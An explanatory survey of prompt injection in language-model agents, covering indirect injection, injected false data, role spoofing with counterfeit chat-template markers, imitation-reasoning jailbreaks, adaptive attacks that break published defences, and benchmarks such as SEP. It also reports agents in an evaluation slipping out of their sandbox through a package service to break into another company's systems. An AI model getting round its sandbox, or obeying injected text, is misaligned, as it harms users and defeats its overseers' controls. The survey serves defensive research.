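# Separating instructions from data, and enforcing safety where AI systems interpret requests

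## How a request becomes an action, and where safety can be enforced

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. Developers train the model to continue text, and it produces only text. The software treats some of that text as commands to search a mailbox, open a web page, change a file or make a payment. Many useful tasks require the agent to process material that someone other than its user wrote.

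An *instruction* is text that is allowed to direct what the agent does, such as the user's request. *Untrusted data* is text that the agent may use as information but must not obey, such as a web page, an incoming email or the output of a tool. This creates a security problem because both reach the model as words, and an order in a stranger's email can be worded exactly like an order from the user.

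Designers can try to enforce the difference between instructions and data at the *interpretation step*, where the system decides which text is an instruction, what is being requested and how much is permitted. They can also add an *action gate*, a check outside the model that allows, blocks or changes a proposed action before it takes effect. Security researchers disagree about how far each can be relied on. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, describes making the model itself more robust as the dominant approach and argues that this cannot be enough on its own.

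### From text to action

In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) adopt the software developer Simon Willison's definition that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", and write the loop out as a short algorithm. Suppose a user types "Pay the invoices in my inbox that fall due this week" to an assistant with access to email and a bank account. The loop then runs as follows.

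1. The software assembles a *system prompt*, which describes the available tools and the rules for the assistant's behaviour. It may add stored preferences and earlier conversation.
2. It appends the user's request and sends the whole list of messages to the model.
3. The model generates its next output. This can be a *tool call*: structured text that names a tool and its arguments, for instance a search of the inbox for invoices.
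4. The software parses the call, runs the tool and appends the result, here the text of several emails, to the same list.
5. The software sends the longer list back to the model, which may now propose a payment. The cycle repeats until the model signals that the task is complete or the software reaches a limit on the number of steps.

OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the same cycle for the company's programming agent. The model generates only the name of a payment tool, a recipient and an amount. Software then uses these to make the payment. Because proposing and executing the payment are separate steps, an action gate can be placed between them.

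The problem starts in step 4. Before the model can process the list, software turns it into *tokens*, short pieces of text in numerical form. Everything is "glued together into a sequence of tokens" (Willison, 2025, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*), and models cannot reliably rank instructions by where they came from.

The sequence does contain signs of origin. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, give the example of an email that a tool returns as labelled fields. The agent can normally rely on the sender's address because the mail service writes it, but the sender writes the subject and body, so an attacker can put anything there. A conventional program separates such fields by exact rules, whereas a model processes the labels and contents together and interprets the boundaries between them probabilistically, so it can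 get them wrong.

### Prompt injection

Now suppose an email in the inbox contains an instruction for the assistant to forward a contract to an outside address. The user does not want this. If the assistant forwards the contract, the sender has carried out a *prompt injection*, an attack in which an AI system obeys text supplied as data as if it were an instruction.

The term "prompt injection" dates from September 2022. Riley Goodside had published examples in which he asked GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to translate a passage into French. The passage told the model to ignore the translation task and output a mocking phrase, and the model did. It did so again after Goodside added a warning that the passage might contain tricks and an instruction to keep translating. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, named the attack and explained that it mattered because developers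 were already building products by joining their own instructions to whatever a member of the public typed.

In those early cases the attacker typed directly into the system. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, described *indirect* prompt injection, in which an attacker leaves text on a web page, in an email or in a code repository and waits for somebody else's system to retrieve it. The attacker needs no account on that system. They demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, among other systems, and found that text on a page could steer the chatbot even when a human reader could not see it. They concluded that retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions, so that processing untrusted text becomes comparable to running a stranger's program.

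Prompt injection is often confused with *jailbreaking*. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) uses the latter word for inducing a model to violate its safety policies. The difference matters in practice because a model that refuses every dangerous request might still follow an injected instruction to forward a contract. Forwarding a contract is an ordinary task for an assistant, but it is wrong in this case because nobody with authority asked for it.

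### Why the comparison with databases misleads

Willison took the name "prompt injection" from SQL injection, a nearly thirty-year-old attack on databases. SQL is a language programs use to send commands to a database. A vulnerable website builds each command by joining fixed text to whatever a visitor types into a form. A visitor can then type characters that end the expected value and begin a new command, which the database runs. A *parameterised query* prevents this attack. The program sends the command with a blank in it and supplies the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats that text as part of the command.

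Willison at first hoped for something similar in language models, with one input for instructions and another for data. Within days, he admitted in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no reliable answer to prompt injection. By April 2023 he had added a note to his original post saying that separate inputs looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the models of the time.

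A second comparison is computer memory, which holds both programs and data. Attackers long exploited this by supplying data that the processor then ran as code. Modern hardware lets the operating system mark a region of memory as writable or executable, but never both. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites this as the kind of separation that agents lack. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that this separation did not end such attacks, because attackers learned to misuse code already in memory.

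In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against comparing prompt injection to SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, explains that parameterised queries work because they enforce a distinction databases already make between commands and values. A language model only predicts the next token, so marking some text as data, or training the model to give it less weight, adds a distinction that the underlying mechanism doesn't have. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully fixed in the way SQL injection was, and that engineers who expect an equivalent fix will build systems that depend on one.

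He proposes instead to regard the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A *confused deputy* is a program with high privileges that somebody with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. One response he recommends is to lower the model's privileges to those of whichever party's text it is processing. In the invoice task, an assistant that has just processed a supplier's email would hold only the supplier's rights. A supplier has no right to pay itself from the user's account, so the rule, applied strictly, would block both the attack and the task.

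David C's argument depends on how present models work, so his "may" is about as strong a claim as it can support. But another difference between agents and databases would remain even with better models. A database never needs to treat a value in a form as an instruction, whereas an agent often needs to follow directions it finds while working, for example when it learns how to use a service from the service's documentation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares this with a web browser, which loads new code from a page and restricts what that code may do. A browser can usually identify the address the code came from, but the source of a sentence in an agent's context is much harder to establish.

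### Three questions inside interpretation

It helps to split the interpretation step into three questions, since a system can answer one correctly and still fail on the others.

The payment request comes from the user, while the emails come from suppliers, strangers and possibly criminals. An email that claims to pass on the user's wishes does not count as a request from the user.

The assistant can misunderstand what is being asked even without an attacker. "This week" might mean the next seven days or the days up to Sunday. A reminder about a bill the user has already paid may look like a new invoice.

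The *grant* is the authority the user has given for the task, in this case to pay certain bills. The assistant's technical access is usually far wider, and its credentials might let it pay anyone or send any file. The principle of *least privilege* requires a system to use no more authority than its task needs, but somebody must first work out what the task needs.

An action gate applies rules, and when the task arrives as an English sentence, those rules have to come from an interpretation of that sentence. If the interpretation is wrong, the gate can reliably enforce the wrong rules. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues strongly for enforcement outside the model, but accepts that enforcing a policy does not establish that the policy captures what the user meant. It treats this as an open research problem.

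### The reference monitor

Computer security has had a standard for judging enforcement points since *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the US Air Force on computers whose users held different security clearances. The threat was a malicious user with a legitimate account. Anderson proposed a *reference monitor* as the defence, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. Anderson set three requirements for this mechanism.

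- It must be tamper-proof, because a check that an attacker can alter protects nothing.
- It must always be invoked. Any program that escapes the check becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same requirements.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

The report applies these to a Honeywell computer of the time. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which made it a reference monitor of sorts. But to read or write files, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with the memory check suspended. The operating system itself did not qualify as a reference monitor, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and testers had already broken into it several times. Anderson also denied that hiring attackers could prove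 a system secure, because if they fail to break in, its security is still unknown.

Engineers still apply these criteria to agents. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) presents a check that runs on every tool call and decides without using a model. A language model that checks its own inputs does poorly on the same criteria, because it processes the attacker's text while deciding and nobody can test it completely.

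Action gates can also fail the standard. In July 2026, agents in an internal OpenAI evaluation broke into systems belonging to the AI company Hugging Face, with no outside attacker directing them. Their sandbox restricted direct connections to the internet. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, the agents got around this by using a shared service for downloading software packages, which could make outside requests on their behalf. Traffic could bypass the restriction, so the check was not always invoked.

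Anderson's reference monitor assumes that the system has already identified each user with certainty. In 1972 a login procedure could establish who was speaking before any program ran, but for an agent the question comes up again with every piece of text it retrieves.

### Two emails, two kinds of protection

The invoice task contains a second trap. Another email in the inbox looks like a genuine bill from a known supplier, with the right amount and due date, but gives a false bank account. The email provides an account number, which the assistant needs for the task, and contains no order that conflicts with the user's.

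Choi and colleagues offer a notation that separates the two kinds of attack. Write *I* for the instructions, *T* for trusted data, *U* for untrusted data and *A* for the attacker's text, which always enters as part of *U*. When an injected instruction succeeds, the model behaves as if *A* had been part of *I*:

LLM(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ LLM(*I* + *A*, *T*, *U*)

When injected data succeeds, the model behaves as if *A* had been part of *T*:

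LLM(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ LLM(*I*, *T* + *A*, *U*)

When an attacker injects data rather than instructions, the agent still performs the user's task, but with the attacker's values in it. Choi and colleagues study a form of this attack in which the attacker's text passes for a record that trusted software wrote. Against the strongest defences they tested, injected instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time, while injected data succeeded up to 50% of the time.

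A false account number needs no such disguise. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) is a closer match for that kind of attack. It presents 90 cases in which planted text corrupts a decision that the task already requires. In one, the platform's records authorise a refund of $899.99, but the buyer's evidence gives the amount as $1,074.99. A defence that detects and removes injected text cut the success rate of attacks on the agent's objective to 2.4%, but false claims about the current state of affairs still succeeded 12.1% of the time. A defence that restricts tool calls by policy barely helped, with 15.4% of attacks succeeding against 17.0% without any defence. The gap between the kinds of attack matters more than the rates themselves, which are not estimates of everyday risk because the tests matched each attack to a task it could affect and used models older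 than today's leading ones.

Zhang and colleagues count both kinds as indirect prompt injection, provided that the text tries to influence a decision its source has no authority to determine. Under the narrower definition given earlier, only the contract email is an injection, and the false account number is false data. Checking the source's authority is useful under either definition. If the user keeps a list of suppliers' accounts, an incoming email has no authority to change it, and software can compare the email with the list. If there is no list, the user has in effect told the assistant to get the account number from the inbox. Zhang and colleagues would then call the false number misinformation, which usually takes independent evidence to detect.

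The two emails therefore need different protections. The system can counter the contract email by treating its text as data, or a gate can block file forwarding during a task that only requires payments. Neither measure stops a payment to the false account, because the assistant follows only the user's instructions and calls the correct tool. Stopping that payment requires checking where the account number came from and confirming it against a trusted record or with a person.

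## What it means to separate instructions from data, and how it is measured

An assistant that treats the contract email as data can report that the sender wants a contract, but it will not send one. More generally, a system with *instruction-data separation* processes the text in its data channel without carrying out any instructions in it. Researchers had blamed prompt injection on poor separation before anyone defined the property precisely enough to measure it. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) provided a definition, a practical test and a dataset, which later researchers have reused and criticised.

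### The definition

Zverev and colleagues treat a language model as a function *g* with two inputs, an instruction and some data. The function returns a probability distribution over outputs because a model can answer the same input in different ways. The definition does not depend on how the model combines the two inputs internally.

The test needs three pieces of text. The task prompt *s* might ask for the sentiment of a passage, and the data prompt *d* is the passage. The *probe* *x* is a short, unrelated request, for instance to give the name for a group of crows. The tester runs the model once with the probe in the instruction, where the model should answer it, and once with the probe in the data, where it is only more text to classify. The *separation score* is the average difference between the two results:

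sep(*g*) = E[ D( *g*(*s*, *x* + *d*), *g*(*s* + *x*, *d*) ) ]

Here E is the average over combinations of task, data and probe, D is any measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and + joins two pieces of text. A model that simply joins its two inputs receives the same string in both runs, so it scores zero. A model that never follows instructions in its data would normally score high.

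A high score shows only that the model behaved differently depending on the probe's position, not that it handled the data correctly. A model that produced nonsense whenever its data contained a question would also score high, because its behavior would be very different in the two runs.

### Witness words and the SEP dataset

Nobody can compute this score directly, because the true distribution of tasks is unknown, there are too many possible outputs to compare, and many companies do not reveal their models' output probabilities. Zverev and colleagues therefore give each probe a *witness*, a word that is very likely to appear if the model answers the probe and very unlikely otherwise. For the probe about crows, the witness is "murder", a word very unlikely to appear in a sentiment analysis of a product launch.

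Their dataset, SEP ("Should it be Executed or Processed?"), contains 9,160 items, each with a task, a passage, a probe and a witness. The researchers wrote 30 broad tasks and 100 probe-witness pairs by hand, and used GPT-4 to generate the more specific tasks and the passages. They randomly placed each probe at the beginning or end of its part so that its position would not determine the result.

The test produces two scores. The *utility score* is the share of all items in which the witness appears when the probe is in the instruction. The *empirical separation score* is the share of those items in which the witness does not appear when the probe is in the data instead.

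In a hypothetical test of 1,000 items, a model outputs the witness for 800 of them when the probes are in the instruction, so its utility is 80%. When the probes are in the data, the witness is missing from 600 of those 800 items, so the separation score is 600/800, or 75%.

Suppose a weaker model outputs the witness for only 300 items in the first run, and omits it for 285 of those in the second. Its separation score is 285/300, or 95%, and its utility is 30%. It appears much safer than the first model, but its separation score excludes the 700 items where it failed to answer the probe even when it should have. A separation score is therefore hard to interpret without the utility score.

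### What the first tests found

Zverev and colleagues tested nine models, the most capable being an April 2024 version of GPT-4. None had separate inputs for instructions and data, so the researchers put the task in the system prompt and the data in the user's message. They then tried to improve the scores, first with prompts that explained which part to obey and then with *fine-tuning*, which is further training on examples of the wanted behaviour. They could not fine-tune the two GPT models. The table shows some of the results in percent.

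| Model | Separation: plain | Separation: best prompt | Separation: fine-tuned | Utility: plain | Utility: best prompt | Utility: fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20.8 | 95.3 | – | 83.3 | 96.6 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 56.6 | 89.5 | – | 79.2 | 83.2 | – |
| Gemma-2B | 73.2 | 92.4 | 95.0 | 36.7 | 15.3 | 30.1 |
| Phi-3-mini | 13.3 | 30.8 | 97.0 | 84.8 | 86.2 | 69.2 |
| Llama-2 (7B) | 44.3 | 62.6 | 93.3 | 83.3 | 59.7 | 16.5 |
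| Average of the seven models other than GPT | 37.5 | 52.6 | 95.5 | 67.8 | 62.3 | 50.0 |

In the plain setting, Gemma-2B, one of the weakest models, had the best separation score, and GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3.5. Zverev and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at doing two things at once, so they classify the passage and also answer the question about crows. The researchers conjecture that scaling models up would not solve the problem.

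The plain scores probably exaggerate the failure. Developers train models to follow requests in the user's message, so a model that answers a question there is doing what it learned to do. GPT-4's improvement to 95.3% shows how much a clear explanation can help, although GPT-4 had written much of the dataset, which may have given it an advantage. At that score, it still answered roughly 400 probes that it should have treated as data. Fine-tuning raised separation in all seven models the researchers tried it on, but average utility fell by almost 18 percentage points.

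These models are now old, and later scores are hard to compare with theirs. *ASIDE* (2025), which changes the model's architecture, keeps the original protocol. *SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026) tests the newer Qwen3.6-27B but uses SEP's items as material for attacks. It reports the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted. Peng and colleagues found that matching the witness word was an unreliable sign of success, so they used it only as a first filter. They then had two language models judge each remaining case three times, and counted a success only if all six judgements agreed. When they combined six fixed attacks, the undefended model failed on 99.4% of the items. That doesn't mean it is worse at separation than the 2024 models, because the original probes were mostly plain questions.

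### What the score leaves out

SEP covers only a single exchange, so it cannot measure delayed effects. In the invoice assistant's loop, an instruction that the model ignores when it first processes an email could still affect a payment several steps later.

SEP also evaluates only the words in a model's answer, not its actions. Forwarding the contract causes harm that answering a stray question about crows does not. A developer therefore cannot tell from a model's separation score how often its mistakes would lead to a harmful tool call, which also depends on the agent's tools and permissions.

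Users would want the assistant to follow some instructions in the data. For example, if a supplier's invoice asks the payer to quote reference 4417, a good assistant would include the number, even though the request comes from an outsider. SEP avoids such cases because its probes are unrelated to the task. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) excludes them explicitly. It defines prompt injection on the assumption that somebody has already told the agent which inputs to trust. This leaves out cases where the agent must work out trust from context, or should follow instructions in the data because they fit the user's request. The assumption makes the training goal precise, but it does not always hold for an agent that learns how to use a service from its documentation.

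SEP tests leave out attacks because Zverev and colleagues wanted to study separation on its own. A defence against prompt injection, however, has to work against people who change their approach when the first attempt fails.

### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

A *static* test uses attacks that someone wrote before seeing the defence. An *adaptive* attacker knows or learns how the defence works, watches how the system responds and revises the attack. Security engineers have long judged defences against adaptive attackers, assuming that the attacker knows the design and has plenty of computing power. Researchers who studied attacks on image classifiers in the 2010s reached the same conclusion after variants of known, simple attacks repeatedly broke published defences.

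*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) applied this standard to twelve defences, some against prompt injection and some against jailbreaking. The developers of most of them had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues chose and tuned an attack for each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. They also ran a competition in which over 500 people tried to break the defences by hand.

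Defences with very different designs failed. Two that use the prompt to make the user's task clearer had let through as few as 1% of static attacks on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, but adaptive attacks succeeded against both over 95% of the time. Attacks on Meta-SecAlign, which trains a model to prefer the user's request to an injected one, succeeded 2% of the time when static and 96% when adaptive. Among four separate detectors that screen the model's input or output, the most resistant let through 71% of adaptive attacks. On a selected set of scenarios, automated search succeeded in 69%, and the human participants, taken together, succeeded in all.

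These results refute the claims of near-total protection, but the percentages cannot be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's original test procedure and those procedures differ. They also gave the attackers large budgets and, for detectors, access to the confidence score. They did not try to measure how much effort an attack takes. They accept that a detector can still be useful against unsophisticated attackers and, like Anderson, that a failed attack does not prove a system secure.

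An attack success rate also depends on how many tries the attacker gets. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, an attacker with 800 attempts against the same defence would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.999⁸⁰⁰, or about 55%. Real adaptive attempts are not independent, since each one can build on what the last one revealed.

Later work found the same gap between static and adaptive results, though its size varies. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the highest attack success rate, averaged over several defences on a small Qwen model, rose from 21.7% to 41.8% when the attacks became adaptive. *AutoDojo* (2026) gives one reason why static results can make a defence look more effective than it is. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the static attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time with no defence, so any defence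 added to that model would appear to work. *PIArena* (2026) reports that defences which do well on one benchmark often fail on another.

Adaptive attacks vary in strength. Peng and colleagues tested Meta-SecAlign on Qwen3.6-27B with SEP items. Static attacks succeeded on 28.9% of items and a basic adaptive attack on 5.5%. The second result alone would suggest that the model is fairly robust. A stronger method, which trains a separate language model to attack each defended model, succeeded on 94.0% of items given ten attempts at each. The same method succeeded on 9.0% of items against Peng and colleagues' own defence.

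Chen and colleagues report a similar improvement on AgentDojo. With 800 attempts per task, attackers succeeded against their newly trained model 8.8% of the time, compared with 78.8% for Meta-SecAlign. So some recent training methods make models much more resistant to adaptive attacks than earlier methods did. But both teams tested their own models, the teams overlap, and a later attacker may do better.

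*RAISED* (2026), which presents another training method, reports such tests more cautiously. Its developers ran an adaptive attack, but the attack program never received a signal it could use to improve. They therefore did not count the result as evidence of robustness and limited their claims to static attacks.

### When the model ignores data it needs

When a model doesn't obey an injected sentence, the attack success rate doesn't show whether the model treated the sentence as data or dropped it, and using stronger attacks doesn't change this. The attack fails in both cases, but dropping the sentence may lose something the user needed. For example, a translator should translate an imperative sentence, and an editor should leave it in the document.

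In *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026) built SecFid, a benchmark of 1,168 examples that distinguishes these outcomes. In one example, the user asks for all the universities in a passage, and the probe is a question about which state Stanford University is in. If the model answers "California", it has obeyed the probe. If it adds Stanford to the list, it has processed the probe as data. If it does neither, it has ignored the probe. Other tasks involve counting, translation and editing.

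Hermon and colleagues define *security* as the share of outputs that do not answer the probe, and *fidelity* as the share that do not ignore it. They tested 48 combinations of models, defences and reasoning settings, and none did well on both measures. Llama 3.3 70B without a defence had the highest fidelity, 96.5%, but only 47.8% security. Adding Meta-SecAlign raised its security to 99.3% but lowered its fidelity to 71.0%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 85.2% on security and 67.7% on fidelity. Letting models reason for longer raised security by up to 12.6 points on average and left fidelity almost unchanged.

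The fidelity score counts every output that does not ignore the probe, including some that fail at the task. A model that answers only "California" has not produced a list with or without Stanford, so its answer lowers the security score but not the fidelity score. The undefended Llama 3.3 70B scored 96.5% on fidelity but processed the probe correctly as data in only 57.1% of cases. Meta-SecAlign raised that share to 70.1%. By this measure, the defence made the model both more secure and better at using its data, although the model also ignored the probe much more often, in 29.0% of cases instead of 3.5%.

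Defences with similar security can differ a great deal in how often the model processes the probe as data rather than ignoring it. Hermon and colleagues looked at the cases in which an undefended Llama 3.1 8B had obeyed the probe. With Meta-SecAlign, the model processed the probe as data in 54.0% of these cases and ignored it in 36.6%. With DefensiveTokens, a defence that adds a few specially trained tokens to the input, it processed the probe as data in only 26.8% and ignored it in 60.3%. With either defence, the model obeyed the probe in at most 3% of these cases.

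Hermon and colleagues reduced the loss by further training the smaller Meta-SecAlign model to prefer processing the probe over ignoring it, and ignoring it over obeying it. They excluded editing tasks from this training, then tested the model on them. The share of editing outputs that ignored the probe fell from 53.5% to 16.8%, while the share that obeyed it stayed around 1%. Some of the trade-off therefore comes from what developers have trained models to do. However, all of these tests used fixed probes, so nobody yet knows whether a model trained this way would resist an adaptive attacker.

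The same problem appears when agents use tools. In 252 scenarios with probes inside tool results, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 never called the attacker's tool. All three would get a perfect score on an ordinary security test, but their fidelity was 53.2%, 72.6% and 67.1%, respectively.

Hermon and colleagues also work out when dropping a suspicious passage is the better choice. Let α be the probability that the passage is unsafe, C_sec the cost of obeying an unsafe passage and C_fid the cost of losing a safe one. Keeping the passage has an expected cost of αC_sec, and dropping it has an expected cost of (1 − α)C_fid. Dropping is better when

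α > C_fid / (C_fid + C_sec)

If obeying an attacker would do 99 times as much harm as losing a safe sentence, the system should drop anything with more than a 1% chance of being unsafe. If losing a safe sentence would do four times as much harm as obeying an attacker, as it might in a translation tool that can take no actions, the threshold is 80%. A better model can estimate α more accurately, but it cannot determine the relative harms, which depend on where it is used. As Hermon and colleagues acknowledge, the calculation considers only keeping or dropping the sentence. An agent with an action gate can also keep the sentence and block a harmful action that follows from it.

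### When nothing marks the boundary

Every test so far gives the model some sign of which text is data, but people often leave that sign out. They type a request, paste a document below it and then add a remark. The model usually receives the whole message as one block of text.

Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, built 300 editing examples in which a casual comment follows the pasted text, and checked whether the comment's content appeared in the edited version. One user's comment about having barely slept appeared in the edited question as "After a sleepless night, I can't decide whether this approach is justified". The model mistook the user's own words for part of the data, even though nobody was attacking the system and the comment didn't ask for anything.

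All 20 models tested made this mistake. With only a line break before the comment, the rate ranged from 7.7% for Llama-3.1-8B to 66.7% for OLMo-2-32B. It was 19.0% for Claude Opus 4.8, 29.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 32.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A blank line did not significantly reduce the rate in any model. Explicit markers around the pasted text reduced it in 19 of the 20 models. With markers, the rate was 2.0% for Claude Opus 4.8, 3.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 11.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

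Models seem to rely partly on whether a remark sounds like the text before it. When Panthi and colleagues replaced the casual remark after a piece of code with text resembling a code comment, Gemini's error rate on the code examples rose from 1% to 76%. The replacements also differed in meaning, so style may not be the whole explanation.

Detected errors fell to zero in ten models when they were told to leave out everything beyond the markers. As a side effect, 16 of the 50 Python programs edited by Claude Opus 4.8 were no longer valid code. In half of those, the model had copied the markers into the program.

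The examples are artificial, in English, and draw on only 24 casual comments. The rates do not show how often this happens in ordinary use. They also count only detected errors, and Panthi and colleagues had not finished checking how many their scoring missed.

Software can supply some of the missing boundaries. Since September 2026, the VS Code chat box for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, has marked pasted text that contains more than 800 characters or more than two line breaks. That threshold would leave a third of the study's examples unmarked. The chat box also has no record of the boundary between the document and the remark if a user writes the whole message in another program and pastes it in one piece.

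## How models tell who is speaking

Software records the boundaries between messages, but not where a pasted document ends within a message. It stores the user's request, the model's replies and each tool result as separate entries and labels each with a *role*, such as system, user, assistant or tool. A model that always identified the role correctly could at least distinguish the contract email, which came from a tool, from a request by the user.

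### Chat templates and the correct rule

The model receives a single sequence of tokens, so the software has to write the roles into that sequence. It uses a *chat template*, a set of formatting rules that marks the start and end of each message and puts the role's name beside the opening marker. According to *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026), providers format tool results differently: OpenAI's interfaces give them their own entry type, while Anthropic's interface places them in labelled blocks inside user messages.

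If the markers were ordinary text, anyone who could send an email could write one. Templates therefore use *special tokens*, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes as reserved vocabulary entries that carry structure rather than linguistic content. The tokenizer, the program that turns text into tokens, should produce them only where the template puts them. If an email contains the characters that spell out a marker, the tokenizer should split them into several ordinary tokens.

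This lets the model reliably find the role of any piece of text, whatever its wording, by going back to the last genuine special token and reading the role that follows it. In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) prove that a very small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, can apply this rule with only two layers to conversations up to a fixed length. The first layer records whether a start marker comes directly before each role word, and the second finds the latest role word that has one.

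A setting in the construction, η, controls how far the network treats a counterfeit marker made of ordinary tokens as genuine. The network always finds the true role at η = 0, but at η = 1 an attacker can change the role by writing a counterfeit. Every value of η gives the same result in conversations without counterfeits, so training on ordinary conversations does not favor the safe value, η = 0. The proof shows that the true role is recoverable, which matters for claims that no model could separate the two channels, but it does not show that a model will learn to recover it in training.

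Other rules also work well on ordinary conversations. A short request usually comes from the user, and a block of structured records usually comes from a tool. A model that learned to rely on these patterns would make few mistakes on such conversations, but it could mistake an email written like a user's request for a message from the user.

### Measuring roles inside the model

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) looked for the role that a model internally assigns to text. They used *linear probes*, simple classifiers that predict some property from the model's activations (the numbers it computes for each token). Real conversations make poor training data for these probes because role labels correlate with writing style. A probe trained on them might learn only that questions tend to come from users.

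Ye and colleagues avoided this by keeping the text constant:

1. They took passages of web text that were not instructions or conversations.
2. They placed each passage under five different roles: system, user, assistant, tool and *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model generates before its answer.
3. They ran the model on all five versions and trained a probe to predict the role from each token's activations. Since the words were identical, only the effect of the label could distinguish the versions.

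For each token the probe gives a probability for every role. Ye and colleagues call the probability of chain of thought the token's "CoTness":

CoTness(*t*) = P(CoT | *h*ₜ)

Here *h*ₜ stands for the activations at token *t*. They define "Userness" and "Toolness" in the same way.

They first applied the probe to a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. With the correct labels, the model's reasoning had an average CoTness of 85%, compared with 3% for the user's text and 5% for the assistant's answers. When they removed all the labels, the reasoning still scored 83%. When they put the entire conversation under the user label, the reasoning again had a CoTness of 85%, and its Userness was only 2%.

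After testing one conversation about gardening, Ye and colleagues repeated the test on 200 real conversations with four open models. This time they put text written by users under the tool label, as happens when an injected command arrives in an email. The text's Userness stayed between 76% and 88%, and its Toolness never exceeded 20%. They call this *role confusion*, in which untrusted text that imitates a role gains that role's authority.

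The last part of that definition, about authority, depends on whether probe scores predict behaviour. A score alone doesn't establish it, because the probe was trained on neutral web text and might respond to something that style and labels share but that doesn't affect what the model does.

### Whether confusion predicts successful attacks

Ye and colleagues tested an attack that adds imitation reasoning to a harmful request. Six OpenAI models complied with at most 4% of harmful requests without the imitation and about 60% on average with it. They then had another model rephrase the imitation to keep its argument but remove the style of the models' reasoning. The attack's success rate fell from 61% to 10%, and the average CoTness of the planted text fell from 79% to 29%. The models' genuine reasoning averaged 68%, lower than the original imitation.

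The second test is closer to the contract email. An agent had to summarise a web page that contained a planted command to send a secret file to an outside server. The command stayed the same, but the text around it came in 212 versions. Some included a claim that the command came from the user. Ye and colleagues measured the Userness of the command alone and grouped 1,000 attempts by that score. The attack succeeded in 2% of attempts in the lowest group and 70% in the highest.

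Versions that claimed to come from the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by Userness. Among the versions that made this claim, higher Userness was still associated with higher success, so the probe captured more than the presence of the claim. However, the 1,000 attempts reused 212 versions of the surrounding text, which may have influenced the agent in ways unrelated to role.

Gupta and Tembey (2026), of the security company Operant AI, provide a partial independent check in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* They adapted the role probe to two newer open models, measuring resemblance to system text rather than user text. They report the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless input, so 0.5 is no better than chance. For successful attacks, this was 0.82 on a Qwen model and 0.80 on a Gemma model. For failed attacks, it was 0.63 and 0.76. The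 direction of these results agrees with Ye and colleagues' account, but across all attacks the probe reached only 0.71 and 0.77, which is modest for a detector.

Ye and colleagues conclude that models resist prompt injection by recognising familiar attacks rather than by identifying where text came from. Results on newer systems fit this explanation but do not confirm it. In 2026, He and colleagues tried imitation reasoning on six coding agents, with 13 harmful objectives and up to ten attempts at each. The attack achieved four objectives on Google's Gemini CLI and none on the other five agents. The models often identified the text as an injection. Ye and colleagues had expected developers to train models to resist this particular attack, and its limited success does not show whether the newer models also track roles better.

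Their account also treats the failure as one of perception, but a model might represent a conflict between roles and still follow the wrong side. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B followed the system message in only 10% of direct conflicts with the user, although a probe of its activations could read a signal about resolving the conflict. Correct information about roles is therefore not enough, and developers also have to train the model to act on it.

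### Content and structure

An attacker can impersonate the user by imitating how users write, the format of a user message, or both. Edelman and colleagues call this *role spoofing* and divide the cues a model might use to identify the speaker into content (the style and sense of a message) and structure (the markers and role words around it).

To separate the two, they showed models a conversation and asked whether a message containing a certain snippet was a tool result. In one version, they merged several real messages into one, so that text from one role appeared inside another role's message, without counterfeit markers. In the other, they filled the messages with random web text, which gives no clue about who sent it, and added counterfeit markers.

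Misleading content hardly ever caused errors in Gemini 3.6 Flash, but counterfeit markers did. GPT-5.4 made more errors with misleading content than with counterfeit markers. Edelman and colleagues warn that these results depend on how the question is worded and so are not a fixed profile of either model.

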